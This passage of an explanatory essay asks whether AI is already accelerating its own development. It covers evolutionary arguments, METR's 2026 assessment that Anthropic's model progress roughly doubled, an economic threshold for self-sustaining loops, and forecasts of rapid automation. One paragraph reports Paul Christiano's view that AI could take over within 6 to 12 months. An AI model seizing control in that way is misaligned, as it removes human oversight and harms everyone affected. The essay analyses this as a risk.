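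Brains nevertheless kept growing for much of that period, which suggests that further improvements in thinking kept giving a reproductive advantage. Natural selection didn't become more effective at producing these improvements, and each step didn't take vastly more time. Yudkowsky concludes that the path from ape to human intelligence shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns. If he's right, we have less reason to expect AI to stall near the human level.

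One problem with this argument is that natural selection favored survival and reproduction, not technology. It may have favored larger brains because they helped people win allies, find mates or outwit rivals, none of which necessarily makes anyone better at designing tools. Competition between people could also have masked diminishing returns. If everyone's rivals were getting smarter, each person might have needed a better brain just to keep up, even if the improvement was less useful in other ways.

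Human technology also depends heavily on culture. If better brains mattered partly because they let knowledge accumulate over generations, a similar improvement in an AI that already had access to human knowledge might advance technology much less.

The argument also covers only part of the loop. Early humans didn't design their descendants' brains, so we can't learn from evolution how much better a smarter designer would be at producing the next improvement. Evolution does offer some evidence that better minds don't suddenly become impossible to find near our level. This weakly supports premise 5, because a sudden limit there would be one of the simplest ways for the premise to fail.

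### Where human research misleads

Evidence from human research could understate or overstate how promising AI is. As a field grows, it may have to hire people who are less talented or less interested in the work. Erdil and colleagues note that adjusting spending for wages may not fully correct for this. If later researchers were weaker than earlier ones, that accounts for part of the fall in research productivity, and the rest reflects ideas getting harder to find. An AI company could avoid this problem by copying its best system.

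Estimates of past returns to AI research may also be too high. AI researchers got more computing power almost every year and benefited from discoveries in other fields. An estimate that leaves out these inputs overstates what the researchers could have achieved alone. Data may be another omitted input. Cunningham and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of that progress came from better filtering of text, which may give only a one-time boost, and some came from new training material that companies spent heavily to produce. AI might learn to make this material itself, but past progress doesn't show that it can.

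To rely less on history, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign teams extra researchers, extra compute or both, then compare their progress. Companies could run a cheaper version with AI researchers instead of additional people. If extra AI researchers helped little without extra compute, that would be direct evidence of a bottleneck. But the experiment would test only the AI available at the time, and later systems might be much better at choosing which experiments to run.

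## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI can increase each year's progress in AI research, as any good tool would. But Premise 5 requires progress to keep accelerating even if companies stop adding people and chips. By late November 2026, there was fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up research, at least at Anthropic, but much less evidence that the acceleration could sustain itself.

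### Eight times as much code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of this code, while the engineer directs and reviews the work. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

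Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated how much eight times as much code raises a researcher's output, given that coding is only part of the job. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the code engineers wrote before 2025. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had then more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and the estimate depends heavily on his assumption. If Claude needs two lines where an engineer would have written one, the eightfold increase is really fourfold.

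Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview, then a new Claude model, had multiplied their output by four, The Decoder reports. Anthropic thinks the real number is somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers, who reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work. People may be using some of the extra speed on tasks that weren't worth doing before, which would explain the gap.

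People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete their tasks. In a later study, developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR still thinks that AI probably sped up such developers by late 2025. The later study may have missed the largest gains, because the developers and tasks that dropped out may be the ones AI helps most.

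Tests of research skill are more direct than surveys, but the results are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they mostly fail at complex debugging problems.

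In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this growth as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. The growth is good evidence that OpenAI believes this, but it measures an input to research rather than the results.

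### Has progress quickened?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, models should be improving faster. The usual measure of their progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks.

Epoch AI compared several curves to see which best described AI progress. A straight line would mean a constant pace. Separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, would mean that a new kind of model raised the pace once. Other curves, such as an exponential, would mean that the pace keeps rising, as it would with a strong feedback loop.

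By Epoch's figures, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. AI research agents can't have caused this speedup to begin, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, only came out in February 2025. In September 2026 Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the best released models still weren't improving noticeably faster by then.

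In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in spring 2026 that it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating. Mythos looked like a jump, but it was a single model, and Anthropic might have achieved the jump through an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't sustain.

Released models may be misleading, however, because companies use their best systems internally before they sell them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with a jump at Mythos, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

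### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The data on those models come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and the use of AI agents. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

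METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

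The result is less certain than its confidence interval implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

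The index also favours tasks that a computer can check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a news report by Chan and Huamani, notes METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. But METR also thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration if the index understates the models' effects in the real world, or if recent signs of even faster growth prove reliable.

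Hardly anyone outside the two organisations can check the result, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies to go faster. This is a reasonable worry, but readers still can't test a conclusion about a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

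METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate but made Anthropic sound much surer than it was.

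METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, Todd's main alternative explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

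The 80% refers to the increase in Anthropic's pace, not to all of its progress. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 index points a year and now gains 20. On METR's guess, AI accounts for 8 of the 10 extra points, so Anthropic would gain 12 a year without it. Anthropic's progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who finishes her code in an hour may still wait a week for computers to run her experiment.

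Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and rarely contributes entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. McCandlish interprets the report to mean that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. The speedup therefore isn't evidence that AI can build its successor alone, but a self-accelerating loop doesn't require AI to work alone.

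A rough calculation suggests that the measured acceleration would require much faster algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so "effective compute", the product of the two, has grown about 13.5-fold a year. In their model, a company that gains index points 1.9 times as fast must increase effective compute about 140-fold a year. If its training compute still grows 4.5-fold, its algorithmic efficiency must improve about 31-fold a year instead of threefold.

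Such a jump is possible, since efficiency here includes better data and better methods after the main training, as well as better algorithms. But it is large enough to make less exciting explanations more plausible, such as an index that favours the tasks on which Claude has improved most. METR thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. It still concluded, after seeing Anthropic's figures on algorithmic efficiency, that progress had roughly doubled, which is a good reason to take the estimate seriously.

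### The 15% threshold

Suppose METR is right that AI has made research much faster. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself is a separate question, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer in September, before METR's report. The version of their condition that they tested multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

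A "unit" of efficiency here is an increase by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms. From data on many models, the economists estimated that one unit adds 6.5 points to a model's score, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimated the return to research at about 1, which means research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. For progress to speed up, an extra 4.5 points must therefore more than double research effort. The threshold for each point is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

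For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive, Anthropic would meet the condition.

Nobody has measured the gain from a single point, so the economists estimated an average. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in March, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. This is well below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

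The real figure may be even lower than 9%, because research also needs compute for experiments, and making engineers more productive doesn't create more of it. If thinking and compute matter equally, four times as much thinking with the same compute only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4%.

However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made researchers only 1.2 times as productive, and the next eight raised that to four times. Each of the later points would then have added about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

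The threshold is no more certain, because the return to research could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. At 0.4, each point would have to raise research effort by nearly 40%. At 2.1, it would have to raise it by only about 7%, so a gain of 9% would already be enough. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of compute for coding models suggests a higher threshold, because if research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, the same progress implies a lower return. The calibration shows what companies need to measure, but it is weak evidence about whether they have passed the threshold.

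### What a doubled pace implies

A loop can double the pace of progress even if it is too weak to sustain its own acceleration. So although Anthropic's progress appears, from METR's report, to have doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, this doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

Suppose people and new chips produce 10 points of progress a year, and each improvement leads to another half as large. Each year's 10 points eventually become 20, so the company's pace rises to 20 points a year and then levels off. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop of strength s likewise multiplies the pace of progress on the index by 1/(1 − s), as long as s is below 1 and outside inputs keep growing at the same rates as before.

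| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast |
| 0.67 | 3 times as fast |
| 0.9 | 10 times as fast |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. So is the economists' estimate, since a gain of 9% per point corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.6, which would eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast. METR's November finding fits the economists' September calibration surprisingly well, although METR measured the pace of progress and the economists started from a survey of staff.

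The doubling could also be temporary. If a company gives all its researchers capable agents within a year, research effort jumps, and progress speeds up until the easier improvements run out. Or the loop could already be above the threshold but still at an early stage. A single comparison between two periods isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them would take several more years of data, or a shorter period in which the pace kept rising while staff and compute grew no faster than before.

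The Slack polls don't settle the matter. Employees reported being about 12 times as productive, which is almost exactly what the calibration requires for a model 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the polls were about a newer and presumably better model, for which the requirement would be higher. They also overstate the gain in research, for the reasons METR gives.

METR's report therefore changes the answer less than the reaction to it suggests. It makes a substantial AI contribution to progress at Anthropic much more likely and a loop strength near zero hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the strength has reached 1. The table also shows why the exact threshold may not matter much in practice. A loop of strength 0.9 never becomes self-sustaining, but it could produce ten years of ordinary progress in one year.

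### Will the loop get stronger?

The people most alarmed by METR's report mostly argue that if AI barely affected research in early 2025 and has doubled the pace of progress by late 2026, better models should soon help even more. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

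The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has greatly changed its forecasts. According to thezvi, Eli Lifland had expected an AI able to take over AI research in about 2030, and now expects it in 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that has since been observed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and found that research could be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

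These forecasters rely on a short trend, though they may be right that the loop is strengthening. METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on about a year of scores, and it was lower before METR added a few unreleased models. Even thezvi, who expects fast progress, wonders why people are so sensitive to exactly which points are on one graph. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The last tasks to be automated may also be much harder than the first, which is a further problem for Todd's extrapolation.

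Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives a reason to expect the trend to last. He thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because researchers can measure progress in it, for example by testing how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Better learning methods also tend to work in many fields. The transformer was invented for translation but turned out to be good at generating images too. Patel accepts that today's AI is worse than humans at almost everything, but he expects narrow progress in AI research to lead to AI that is better at nearly everything, and superintelligence by 2030.

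Cindy Wu objects that defining a good measure is most of the work. A company has to turn a vague ability into something it can score, and make sure the model can't score well without having that ability, which takes data and carefully built test environments. Patel replies that machine learning researchers already do much of this work without expertise in other fields. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pre-training, the first stage of training, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and the use of artificially generated text.

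Patel's study supports his view of pre-training, but Wu's objection is mostly about what comes after it. Measuring how well an AI predicts text doesn't show whether it is good at running a company. If such abilities need human feedback or years of practical experience, AI research could keep getting faster without producing the general ability that Patel expects. METR's warning about messy tasks concerns the same gap, which neither side has measured well so far.

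The loop may also weaken. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI agents working alone on an algorithm may find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down, a pattern people have widely observed. The cost of ever larger computers may also outgrow what the economy can pay for. In August 2025, before any of this evidence was available, experts gave a median chance of 20% to a tripling in the growth rate of effective compute by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. Those forecasts may now be too low, since Anthropic would be nearly halfway to that tripling if METR's estimate is right and continues to hold.

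Politics could slow the loop even if the technology allows it to speed up. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, which matters a lot if better algorithms still need bigger computers. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September.
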